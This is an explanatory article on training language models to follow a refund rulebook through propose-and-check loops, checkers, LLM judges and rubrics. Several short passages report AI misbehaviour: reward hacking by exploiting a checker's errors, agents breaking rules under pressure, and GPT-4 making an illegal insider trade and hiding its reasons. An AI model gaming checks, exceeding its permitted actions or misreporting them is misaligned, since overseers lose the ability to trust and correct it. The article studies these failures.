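# Training language models to follow rules on their own checked answers

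## What is a propose-and-check loop, and where does it come from?

A propose-and-check loop is a way of training a language model partly on its own answers. The model answers a batch of questions, a checker accepts some answers and rejects the rest, and a developer trains the model further on the accepted ones. The process then repeats with the updated model. Since 2022 researchers have used such loops mostly for mathematics and programming, where a short program can often check whether an answer is right. The same loop could teach a model to follow a set of rules, such as a company's policy or a professional code. This is attractive because people who know the rules well are slow and expensive, while questions the rules apply to are plentiful.

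Suppose a shop wants a language model to handle refund requests using a one-page rulebook. Customers can return unused goods for a refund within 30 days of purchase. Sale goods can only be exchanged. Faulty items can be returned for a full refund within a year. The model must confirm the amount with the customer before paying out, and must refuse anything the rules do not allow. Benchmarks already contain longer rulebooks. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, requires the model to identify the customer by email or by name and zip code, to list the details of a return or exchange and get an explicit yes before it changes the database, and to deny requests that go against the policy.

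Rule adherence means following a stated set of rules, including in cases the rules do not spell out and when there is an incentive to break them. For example, a customer might have bought a kettle in the sale 40 days ago that has now stopped working. The 30-day clause points to a refusal, the sale clause to an exchange and the fault clause to a refund. The page does not rank these clauses, though most people would probably apply the fault clause.

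Staff at the shop have marked the correct decision on 60 past requests. Each decision is a reference answer, which is an answer to a particular question that people or a trusted program have marked as correct. The shop also has 1,000 customer questions, including the one about the kettle, that nobody has marked. These are unlabelled queries. If the shop keeps some of its 60 reference answers out of the loop and uses them only to measure the result, those answers form an audit set.

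### One round of the loop

The student is the model that proposes answers and then learns from the accepted ones. A round goes as follows.

1. The developer puts the rulebook into the student's prompt, adds one of the 1,000 questions and samples several answers, say eight, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The checker accepts or rejects each of the 8,000 answers. It can be a matching program, a test, a trained classifier or a language model, in which case researchers call it an LLM judge.
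3. The developer discards the rejected answers. Many developers also remove near-duplicates and cap the number of answers per question, since easy questions would otherwise crowd out hard ones.
4. The developer trains the student on the accepted answers, usually with the rulebook taken out of the prompt, so that the student learns to answer without the text as it did with the text in view (context distillation).
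5. The updated student answers the questions again, and the developer stops when performance on held-out cases no longer rises.

Eight answers per question is on the low side. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that successful implementations have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per question.

An accepted answer is one that the checker passed, whether or not it is correct. The checker's false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and its false-reject rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write these rates as conditional probabilities in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. Let *r\** be 1 when an answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *r̃* be 1 when the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. The false-accept rate is P(*r̃* = 1 | *r\** = 0), and the false-reject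 rate is P(*r̃* = 0 | *r\** = 1).

The share of errors in the training data depends on the student as well as the checker's two error rates. Suppose 6,000 of the shop's 8,000 answers are correct, and the checker has a false-accept rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 5%. It passes 5,700 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so about 3.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If a weaker student gets only half of the 8,000 right, the same checker passes 3,800 correct answers and 400 wrong ones, and about 9.5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

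Step 4 is usually fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples to make each word of an example more likely given the words before it. Preference training instead uses pairs of answers and widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse one. In *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024) built such pairs without human labels. Their model answered each question ten times with a Wikipedia passage in view and ten times without it. It also wrote one more answer from the passage by picking the most likely word at every step. This last answer became the preferred one, and the rejected one was whichever answer written without the passage most contradicted the preferred answer.

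Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to produce higher-scoring answers more often, and in a propose-and-check loop the checker gives the score. Any training that favours answers that pass the checker risks reward hacking, in which the model passes by exploiting the checker's errors instead of doing the task.

### Applying a rule and keeping to it

A model may misapply a rule, for instance by counting the 30 days from delivery when the rule is to count from purchase. It may also apply the rule correctly but then break it because something rewards doing so. If the customer threatens a bad review, or the shop rates the model by customer satisfaction, the model may give a refund that it has concluded it should refuse.

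Models can misapply a rule even when it is in the prompt. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested three models on poker decisions against a game-theoretic rule and found that stating the rule in the prompt did not reliably raise the share of decisions that followed it for any of them. Claude Haiku, a small model, knew the rule but misapplied it. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied the rule but worked from noisy estimates of its chances of winning, and its best result was 59.9%. In step 1 of the loop, then, a student that answers with the rulebook in view will still propose wrong answers, and the checker has to catch them.

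Departures from the rules under pressure look different in the data because the agent still does the task well. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduced MAC-Bench, a test that turns regulations into small checkable rules and applies them to everything an agent does with its tools. Under combined high pressure, GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded at 96.8% of its tasks but complied with the rules in 38.5%. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader under pressure from its manager. It made an illegal insider trade and hid its reasons when it reported back. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) recounts this experiment and extends it to workplace compliance.

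Newer models seem to resist pressure better where the rule is explicit. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), agents doing audit work almost never moved towards the figure the client's management wanted, and an inducement made them yield less. Human auditors in earlier studies gave way to both client pressure and career incentives. The agents differed from one another where professional norms leave room for judgement. For example, GPT-6 and Claude models responded differently when a partner in the firm hinted at a promotion. However, a one-page refund policy leaves far more to judgement than the long, detailed written standards of auditing.

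For the shop, this means that polite, ordinary questions mainly test whether a model can apply the rules. Testing whether it keeps to them requires some pressure to break them, which the benchmark τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, provides. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a setup in which a simulated customer makes demands on an agent that holds a policy document, and a scoring program compares the final state of the shop's database with an annotated goal. Another measure, pass^k, tests whether the agent behaves consistently across repeated runs of the same trial.

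### From pseudo-labels to verifiable rewards

The idea of training a model on its own output predates today's language models. In self-training, a model learns from a small labelled set, labels a larger unlabelled set, and then trains on those "pseudo-labels" as if they were real. In *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) trace the approach to work by Yarowsky in 1995 and say its typical weakness is that errors in the pseudo-labels spread into the next round.

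Their own system, ASTRA, added a second source of labels, rough rules of thumb. One rule labels every question containing "when" as a question about a number, which is right for a question about Shakespeare's date of birth but wrong for "When would such a rule be justified?" ASTRA is not an example of rule adherence, because the model doesn't have to follow these rules, but its amount of data does resemble the shop's. On a task of sorting questions into six types, it had 68 labelled examples, 5,000 unlabelled ones and 68 rules. For each question, a second network, the teacher, gave each rule's label and the student's own label a weight between 0 and 1, and the student then trained on the weighted result. Training on the labelled examples alone reached 66.5% accuracy, plain self-training 71.1% and ASTRA 80.3%. Proposing one of six labels is much simpler than proposing a written answer to a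 customer.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to written reasoning. It started with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, ten worked examples, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about common sense, each with its correct answer but no reasoning. The model proposed a chain of reasoning and an answer to each question. A program checked only the answer against the dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer, asked for reasoning that would lead there, and trained on the result as though the model had had no hint. GPT-J reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. It also scored 12.5 percentage points higher than a version trained to give answers without reasoning.

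Zelikman and colleagues also pointed out that this filter is close to reinforcement learning. If a correct answer earns a score of 1 and a wrong one 0, the direction in which RL changes the model is

$$\nabla J = \sum_{(x,\,y)} \mathbb{E}_{(z,\,a) \sim M(x)} \big[ s(a, y)\, \nabla \log M(z, a \mid x) \big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ its reference answer, and $z$ and $a$ the reasoning and answer that the model $M$ proposes. The score $s(a, y)$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer has no more effect than if it were deleted from the training data. STaR approximates this, since it uses the model's most likely answer instead of the random samples in the formula, and trains for several steps on the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) later described fine-tuning, preference training and several RL algorithms in a common form. The methods differ in where the answers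 come from and in the number that multiplies each answer's contribution, which for filtered answers is again 1 or 0.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) dropped the hints and sampled far more solutions in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They called their version rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removed those with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, but only 5.25 distinct ones. Training on these raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling the solutions of several models raised it to 49.3%. The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing. It produced an average of 88.7 correct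 solutions per problem but only 2.78 distinct ones, so filtering left little new to train on.

Yuan and colleagues ran a single round. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) repeated the cycle in *Beyond Human Data* and called the method ReST-EM. They checked final answers to competition mathematics problems against the known answers, and ran proposed programs on test cases. On mathematics, the larger of their PaLM 2 models scored 41.9% after three rounds, and 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On programming, most of the gain came in the first round and further rounds lowered the score. They suspected overfitting, because the programming training set had only 2,342 problems. They also found that the models learned more from their own accepted solutions than from solutions written by people, even when each source supplied only one solution per problem.

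This kind of method has no single standard name, and "propose-and-check loop" is a plain description rather than a term from the literature. Singh and colleagues compare their method with STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, ReST, RAFT and expert iteration, which dates from 2017 and paired a model with a search procedure. They show that most of these are variants of one procedure, with differences such as whether each round restarts from the original model and whether there is more than one round. Lambert notes that rejection sampling has no canonical implementation.

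The most widely used descendant is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier loops filtered a batch of answers and then fine-tuned on it, while RLVR scores answers and updates the model continually. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and described the method as a simplified form of earlier bootstrapping approaches such as STaR. An answer earned 10 points if a program verified it and 0 if not, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The roughly 30,000 training prompts came from two collections of math problems with known answers and a set of instructions with constraints on the response. Each instruction had a function to test whether the response met its constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 81.1% to 82.4% on a test of such constraints. These constraints are the closest thing to rules in this history,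 but a few lines of code can test them. OpenAI and DeepSeek applied this kind of training successfully at scale with o1 and R1, and according to Gupta and Joshi, it is now the basis of most open reasoning models.

From STaR to *Tulu 3*, the training questions came with an answer key, test suite or constraint function. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes the usual filter, which discards every response to a question $x_i$ that does not match the known answer $y_i$. The shop cannot use this filter on its 1,000 questions because they have no $y_i$.

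Some recent loops filter answers without comparing them with anything that a person has marked as correct. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model proposes several solutions to each unlabelled question, judges them itself in three stages, repeating its judgements at each stage, and then trains on those that pass. Yeo and colleagues dropped a question when answers written from the same passage contradicted one another too much. A mistake that the model makes consistently can pass either filter. The shop has 60 marked decisions, but they belong to other questions. Even if none of them concerns a faulty item from a sale, the checker has to accept or reject the student's answer about the kettle.

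## How does a checker decide whether an answer agrees with its reference?

In one of the 60 requests that the shop's staff have marked, a customer bought a kettle at full price for £35 twenty days ago, has used it every morning, and now it will not switch on. The reference answer is the staff's decision, a full refund. The student replies with a paragraph that apologises for the fault and offers to return £35 to the customer's card once the customer confirms. A person can see that the paragraph and the reference agree, but a checker has to decide yes or no by comparing two quite different texts.

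### Matching programs

A matching program first extracts the final answer from the response, usually by looking for an agreed marker such as a box around the result. It then normalises the answer and the reference by stripping out spaces, punctuation and formatting, so that "£35.00" and "35" are treated as the same. Finally, it compares the two as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions. To use such a program, the shop would have to make every answer end in a fixed form, such as a decision (refund, exchange or refuse) and an amount.

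*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used matching programs on models' answers to problems from four mathematics collections. It compared the programs' verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with people in a check on 1,000 examples. On a strong reasoning model's answers, the programs had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Their recall, which is the share of correct answers they accepted (one minus the false-reject rate), averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the program. On a broader set of questions that includes physics and finance, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, so even the best program rejected 42% of the correct answers.

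The rejected answers often needed only a conversion to match the reference. For example, one program rejected 45° because the reference was π/4. Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to match.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested the programs on rewritten reference answers instead of models' answers. The rewrites kept the same mathematical meaning by construction, so every rejection was an error. Across 307,420 verdicts, four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Much of this comes from configuration. Gupta and Joshi report from the same audit that spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one checker's failures on the answer forms it was meant to handle.

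The audit also found a false accept. One program allows a numerical error up to a fixed fraction of the reference, so once the reference reaches 10,000, it always passes an answer that is off by one. This is harmless for a shop that pays out sums of £35, but a rule that counts days or items needs an exact comparison.

### LLM judges with the reference in view

An LLM judge is given the question, the reference and the student's answer in one prompt and asked whether the answer agrees with the reference. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o to compare the two step by step and then output a 1 or a 0, adding that it need not answer the question itself. The judge can easily handle the student's paragraph about the kettle, so the shop doesn't need a fixed answer format.

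The drawback of an LLM judge is that it passes more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi give figures from a study that ran both kinds of checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The matching program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. The LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. Suppose that 6,000 of the shop's 8,000 sampled answers are correct. At those error rates, the program would pass 5,376 answers, all correct. The judge would pass 5,700, of which 672 (11.8%) would be wrong.

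Matching programs tend to reject correct answers, while judges tend to accept wrong ones. A matching program accepts an answer only if its rules can turn the answer into the reference, so it rejects any phrasing that the programmer did not foresee. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, because two answers that mean different things seldom normalise to the same string. A judge estimates whether two texts mean the same thing, and the tolerance that lets it accept a new phrasing also lets it accept a near miss. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict program rejected *f(x) = 2x* because the model had put a box around the whole equation, while OpenAI's o3, acting as judge, gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

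This is only a tendency. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it. One trained scoring model for mathematics passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The reference also affects the direction of error. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared 624 answers to factual questions with their references and were too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times, mostly because the references were incomplete. If the shop's reference contains only "full refund", a judge can't determine from it whether "refund or replacement, whichever you prefer" is also acceptable.

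Matching programs rarely accept a wrong answer, so a checker can run the program first and use a judge only for the answers it rejects. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall on mathematics by about 3 percentage points and kept precision at about 98%. When they used the combination to train a 7-billion-parameter model by RL, average accuracy on mathematics tests peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the matching program alone. Some judges did worse once the model being trained found answers that fooled them, a separate problem from their error rate on ordinary answers.

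### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A shop's rules can differ from the common practice a judge learned from its training data. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what happens when the two conflict. They took questions from four datasets, replaced each reference with a different answer, and wrote one candidate answer to match the original and another to match the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the candidate that matches the replacement and reject the one that matches the original.

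Most of the thirteen judges had trouble grading against a replaced reference. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements. It fell from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible replacements, which are closer to the shop's case. The judges typically erred by rejecting an answer that matched the reference in the prompt. Accuracy barely dropped when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given, so the judges could do the task and failed only when the reference contradicted what they had learned.

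Bigger models were not reliably better, and neither detailed instructions nor a request to reason step by step solved the problem. Models trained to reason did much better. Qwen-3-30B lost up to 49.3 points, its reasoning version lost up to 13.8, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8. This may be a small worry for a shop that can afford a recent judge. A shop with a cheap judge should check how it handles the sale clause, since many retailers refund sale goods and the judge may have learned that retailers should.

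### How much a reference helps a judge

Judges can also work without a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what a reference adds on open-ended instructions, where no program can test the answer. Each judge saw an instruction and two answers and had to pick the one that human annotators preferred. Eleven open models served as judges on five benchmarks. Every comparison ran twice, with the answers in swapped order, because judges tend to favour a position. The references were good answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o, but no person had marked them as correct.

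The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the reference. With a standard prompt, the judges agreed with people 72.3% of the time without a reference and 74.0% with one. The researchers' own prompt, RefEval, has the judge check facts against the reference, study how the reference fulfils the instruction, and mark down material that goes beyond it. Agreement was 79.1% with RefEval, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt without the reference. A second prompt, RefMatch, only has the judge decide which answer is more like the reference, and it scored 77.7%.

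Weak judges gained the most from a reference. Llama-3-8B went from 72.3% with the researchers' reference-free prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, while Llama-3.1-70B went only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly worse with a reference than without. A strong judge needs a better reference than it could write itself. On a set of deliberately misleading examples, GPT-4o scored 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with one it had written, and 88.4% after people had corrected the references. This result is encouraging for the shop, whose references come from staff who know the rules.

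Most of these tests had the judges choose between two answers, but a propose-and-check loop usually needs a verdict on one. Shi and colleagues also had the judges rate single answers from 1 to 5 and inferred the preferred answer from the ratings. Adding the reference raised the open models' average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%.

They then used the judges for training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, at a cost of about $40. They first fine-tuned two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to imitate these references. Each model then wrote five answers per instruction and compared all ten pairs itself, using the reference. The best and worst answers became a pair for preference training. The scores below come from two tests in which a strong LLM compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

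| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then pairs chosen by word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then pairs chosen by the model without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
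| Then pairs chosen by the model with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then pairs chosen by ArmoRM, a trained scoring model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Imitating the references brought the largest gain in three of the four columns. The exception was Llama-3-8B on Arena-Hard, where imitation added 15.1 points and the preference training that followed, with a judge that saw the references, added 16.5. Showing the judge the references added 2.3 to 5.6 points over judging without them, enough to match a scoring model trained on a large amount of preference data. The benefit was clearest for coding and mathematics. It also held with weaker references. When they came from GPT-4o-mini, training with a judge that saw them still produced a better Llama model than training with one that didn't, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

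This is of limited use to the shop because the tests used an LLM to judge how good the answers were, and none of them involved a rulebook. Also, each of the 60,000 training instructions had its own reference, while the shop has references for only 60 of 1,060 requests.

### Turning a checker's mistakes into rules

Some of a judge's mistakes recur, and a developer can write those down. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) automates this without retraining any model. It runs GPT-5.4-Mini as the judge on 5,000 examples, each with a question, a reference, an answer and the correct verdict, then groups the judge's errors by answer type and error type. GPT-5.5 drafts a "rule card" for each group that recurs. The card sets out when the rule applies, how to compare the answer with the reference, when to abstain, and which examples support the rule or mark its limits.

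One card came from a question that asked for a torque in newton metres. The reference was 6.79 Nm and the answer was 6.79. The card's rule is to accept the bare number only if the question itself fixes the unit and the answer contains a single final number, and otherwise to abstain. Another card covers yes-or-no questions, where a long and sensible explanation may end in the wrong word. Its rule is to compare only the final labels and reject the answer if they conflict.

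A card whose comparison is mechanical becomes a small program that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The program must get its supporting examples right, make no mistakes on similar-looking counterexamples, cover something existing programs do not, and cause no new errors on a rerun of the whole pool of 5,000. Cards that call for judgement become extra guidance in the judge's prompt. The programs run first, and the judge handles whatever they all abstain on.

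On four benchmarks of checking accuracy, exact text matching averaged 57.4% and GPT-5.4-Mini with the standard prompts averaged 91.0%. This suggests that recent judges are much better than the one that passed a third of wrong answers on MATH-500. Improved prompt guidance raised GPT-5.4-Mini's average to 91.3%, and adding the programs raised it to 93.05%. The programs settled 32% of cases without calling the model, corrected 149 of the model's errors, and never contradicted a benchmark label. Zhao and colleagues also read 80 of the remaining disagreements and attributed 53 to ambiguous questions or doubtful labels.

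A card for the shop might state that "full refund" and "£35" agree when the order record shows a price of £35. The method suits a rulebook because staff can read and correct the cards. But the method learned from 5,000 labelled verdicts, and with the shop's 60 references, few mistakes would recur often enough to distinguish a pattern from chance.

### Scoring by the probability of the reference

The student can also provide the score itself, with no separate checker. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, let the student write its reasoning and an answer, then cut out the answer and put the reference in its place. They feed this text back to the student and read off the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the reference. If the reasoning leads towards the reference, these probabilities are high. For a reference $y^*$ with $|y^*|$ tokens, the score is

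$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i \in y^*} p_i, \qquad \hat r = \mathrm{clip}(r - r',\ 0,\ 1)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $r'$ is the same average when the reference follows the question with no reasoning in between. Subtracting $r'$ removes the credit for references that are easy to guess. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Multiplying the token probabilities would give the likelihood of the whole reference, but one low-probability token can dominate the product. Yu and colleagues compare the sequences (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), which might differ only because the reference uses a rarer synonym. Their products differ fivefold (0.0063 and 0.0315), while their averages are nearly equal (0.54 and 0.55).

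They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics, each with a reference. The trained model averaged 53.6% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 52.6% when a matching program gave the score and 52.0% for a method that uses a specially trained checking model. Gupta and Joshi use a more direct measure, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. That chance was about 0.90 for this score, 0.69 for a checking model and 0.61 for a matching program.

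The score is a number, so a loop that filters answers needs a cut-off, and Yu and colleagues found it hard to set one that works for every question. They avoided the problem by dropping questions on which all of the student's attempts scored about the same. The calculation also leaves out the student's own final answer, so a response whose reasoning about the kettle points to a refund can still score well even if its last line offers an exchange.

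### Rubrics

A rubric splits the reference into separate criteria. For the kettle, the criteria might be that the answer grants a refund, gives the amount as £35, relies on the fault clause, asks the customer to confirm before the refund is paid, and promises nothing further. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is a weighted sum of those marks. For a pass-or-fail verdict, a developer can require all the criteria or only the essential ones.

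Rubric judges' errors are also mostly false accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that one weak judge, measured against a panel of leading models, had a false-accept rate of 10.3% and a false-reject rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. A rubric can also be wrong itself, by leaving out something important or rewarding something trivial, and a more accurate judge doesn't fix that. References help here too. In one study that the survey covers, a model trained on rubrics written with a reference answer in view scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one.

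### Running a test of the rule

Some rules can be written directly as code. A function can take the purchase date, the request date and the decision, and return false if the student refunded an unused item on day 31. Because it checks the decision against the rule rather than a reference answer, it also works on questions that have no reference. But someone has to write the function, and it may be wrong.

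Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, had a language model write the functions. Their method, AutoIF, showed early on that a model could produce both its own tests and the training data that passed them.

1. People write a small set of instructions with one constraint each, such as a limit on length, and the model rewrites them into many more.
2. For each instruction, the model writes several checking functions and several test cases, which are sample responses marked as obeying or breaking the constraint.
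3. The functions and test cases check each other. A function must run and give the right result on more than half of the test cases, and more than half of the functions must get a test case right. An instruction with no surviving function or test case drops out.
4. The model translates each function back into an instruction without seeing the original. A second model compares the two and removes any pair that contradict each other.
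5. The developers attach the surviving instructions to real user questions, and the model writes several responses to each. A response survives if it passes more than half of the functions. The model also rates from 1 to 10 how well instruction, question and response fit together, which removes absurd combinations such as a news article in two words, and anything below 8 goes.

Responses that pass become fine-tuning data, and each pair for preference training combines a passing response with one that fails every function. Qwen2-72B generated 123,000 examples, but only about 10,000 fine-tuning examples and 4,000 pairs remained after filtering.

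These results are for models from 2024. On IFEval, which tests constraints that code can check, Qwen2-72B rose from 86.9% to 88.0% and LLaMA3-70B from 88.8% to 90.4% after each trained on its own data. On a stricter score, which requires a response to meet all of its constraints, the much smaller Qwen2-7B rose from 43.6% to 46.6% with data from Qwen2-72B and to 59.5% with data from GPT-4. On FollowBench, which includes constraints that code cannot check, Qwen2-7B gained only 4.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. Without any of the quality filters, its IFEval gain with Qwen2-72B's data would have been 0.8 points instead of 3.0.

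Steps 3 and 4 catch different mistakes. If the model misreads the shop's first rule and counts 30 days from delivery, its functions and test cases will probably contain the same misreading, so they will agree and pass step 3. Step 4 is more likely to catch the mistake, because the function translates back as "within 30 days of delivery", which contradicts the original rule.

Tests that people write also have gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a set of small programming exercises, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. Of the tests that models wrote for software repairs, 61.9% had the opposite fault and rejected the known correct repair.

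### A right decision from the wrong clause

Two answers grant a £35 refund for the kettle that broke after 20 days. One does so because faulty items can be returned within a year, the other because the customer bought the kettle less than 30 days ago. The second answer is wrong about the rules, since the 30-day clause covers only unused goods and this customer has used the kettle every morning.

If the reference contains only the decision, a matching program accepts both answers. So does a test that checks the shop's database, because the same £35 leaves the account. The probability score may also be high for both, since either line of reasoning makes "full refund" a likely conclusion. Gupta and Joshi note that whether this counts as a false accept depends on what the developer wants to reward. It should count if the goal is rule adherence, because a student that trains on the second answer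 learns that used goods fall under the 30-day clause, and may then refuse a customer whose kettle breaks on day 40.

An LLM judge with the rulebook in its prompt could detect the mistake but might still pass the answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared LLM judges with expert graders on mathematics solutions and found the judges too generous when a solution looked plausible or reached the correct final answer. In two of the cases it describes, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too high a mark. The shop's prompt should therefore explicitly instruct the judge to fail any answer based on the wrong clause.

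The reference also has to give the judge something to compare with. For this kettle it needs four things:

- the decision and the amount: a full refund of £35;
- the clause that settles the case: faulty items, within a year;
- the facts that bring the case under that clause: the kettle has stopped working, and the customer bought it 20 days ago;
- the clause that seems to apply but does not, with the reason: the 30-day clause, because the customer has used the kettle.

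Each line can become a criterion in a rubric. A matching program can check the second line if the student must end its answer with the number of the clause it applied. The fourth line takes staff the longest to write, but it describes the likely mistake.

A reference that records only a decision can still expose a wrong clause if the clauses lead to different decisions. If the full-price kettle had broken on day 40, the 30-day clause would have led to a refusal and the fault clause to a refund, so the decision alone would have revealed the error. For the kettle bought in the sale 40 days ago, the three clauses lead to three different decisions, so each decision identifies the clause used. However, that request is one of the 1,000 that nobody has marked.

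## How can a few references check answers to questions that have none?

The shop's 60 marked cases can still help indirectly with requests that nobody has marked, such as the one about the sale kettle. A developer can use them to train the student, to train a checker, to choose which unmarked requests to trust, or to steady the training while using another score for the unmarked requests. Researchers call training on a mix of labelled and unlabelled requests semi-supervised training. *DE-Venus* (2026) puts it in one pipeline with training on no labels and training on faulty ones, because the three differ mainly in how many trusted answers there are and how reliable the substitutes are.

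### Loops with no references

The simplest substitute for a reference is a majority vote among the student's own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses this vote for RL.

1. The student writes 32 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and groups the identical ones. Responses with no readable answer don't vote.
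3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each response scores 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The student gets one RL update from these scores, and the updated student votes on the next batch of questions.

The method assumes that correct answers to a problem agree while wrong ones differ, which is often true in mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, then tested the model on competition problems that weren't in those sets. On two of the sets, the method's peak accuracy matched that of RL with the true answers. On the hardest set, which has 17,398 problems, the method reached about 75% of the performance that RL with the true answers eventually achieved, and then its accuracy collapsed.

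The shop could group answers by decision and amount. If five of the student's eight answers about the sale kettle offer an exchange and three offer a refund, the exchange is marked correct by majority vote, and training makes the student more likely to offer it.

*DecomposeRL* (2026) uses a similar vote outside mathematics, to train a model that checks claims against a document. When a claim has no label, part of the score uses the model's most common verdict in place of the true one. Agreement tracks correctness closely when the document settles the claim, because most attempts then reach the same verdict. For refund requests, the document is the rulebook. It settles many of them, but not the sale kettle case, because it doesn't rank its clauses.

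*Self-Verified Distillation* replaces the vote with three checks, all run by the model that wrote the answer. In the first, called cycle consistency, the model reads only the answer, guesses the question, and judges whether its guess matches the real one. In the second, it looks for errors of fact and logic, and in the third, it judges whether the answer is correct. Each check runs five times, and a single negative verdict rejects the answer. The assumption is that a model recognises wrong answers more reliably than it avoids writing them.

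With eight answers per question, this raised Qwen3-4B from 59.3% to 69.3% on one mathematics competition and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another, an average gain of 8.4 points. Using a single prompt to check whether the answer was correct, also repeated five times, gave a gain of 4.9 points. In programming, training on unfiltered answers made the model worse. The researchers did use references in one step, when they chose which version of the model to keep using benchmarks with known answers.

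Cycle consistency takes two calls to the model, so each answer needs up to 20 calls to check, and the shop's 8,000 answers would need up to 160,000. The checks would probably catch a reply about the kettle that never mentions the fault, because nobody could reconstruct the question from it. They are much less likely to catch a reply that treats the sale clause as overriding the fault clause, since the model would read the clauses the same way in every check.

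### Passing labels on through similar cases

SemiEvol, the method that Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Semi-supervised Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, uses each label both as training data and as an example in the prompt.

1. Fine-tune the starting model on the labelled questions.
2. Convert every question into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For each unlabelled query, find the three labelled questions with the nearest vectors and put them in the prompt with their reference answers.
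3. Have four differently configured models answer the query. The model from step 1 compares the four answers and selects or combines them into one.
4. Measure the model's confidence in that answer, and keep the more confident half of the answers.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the labelled questions and the kept answers together.

The confidence measure in step 4 is the average surprise per token:

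$$H(\tilde y) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log P(r_k \mid t,\ r_{<k})$$

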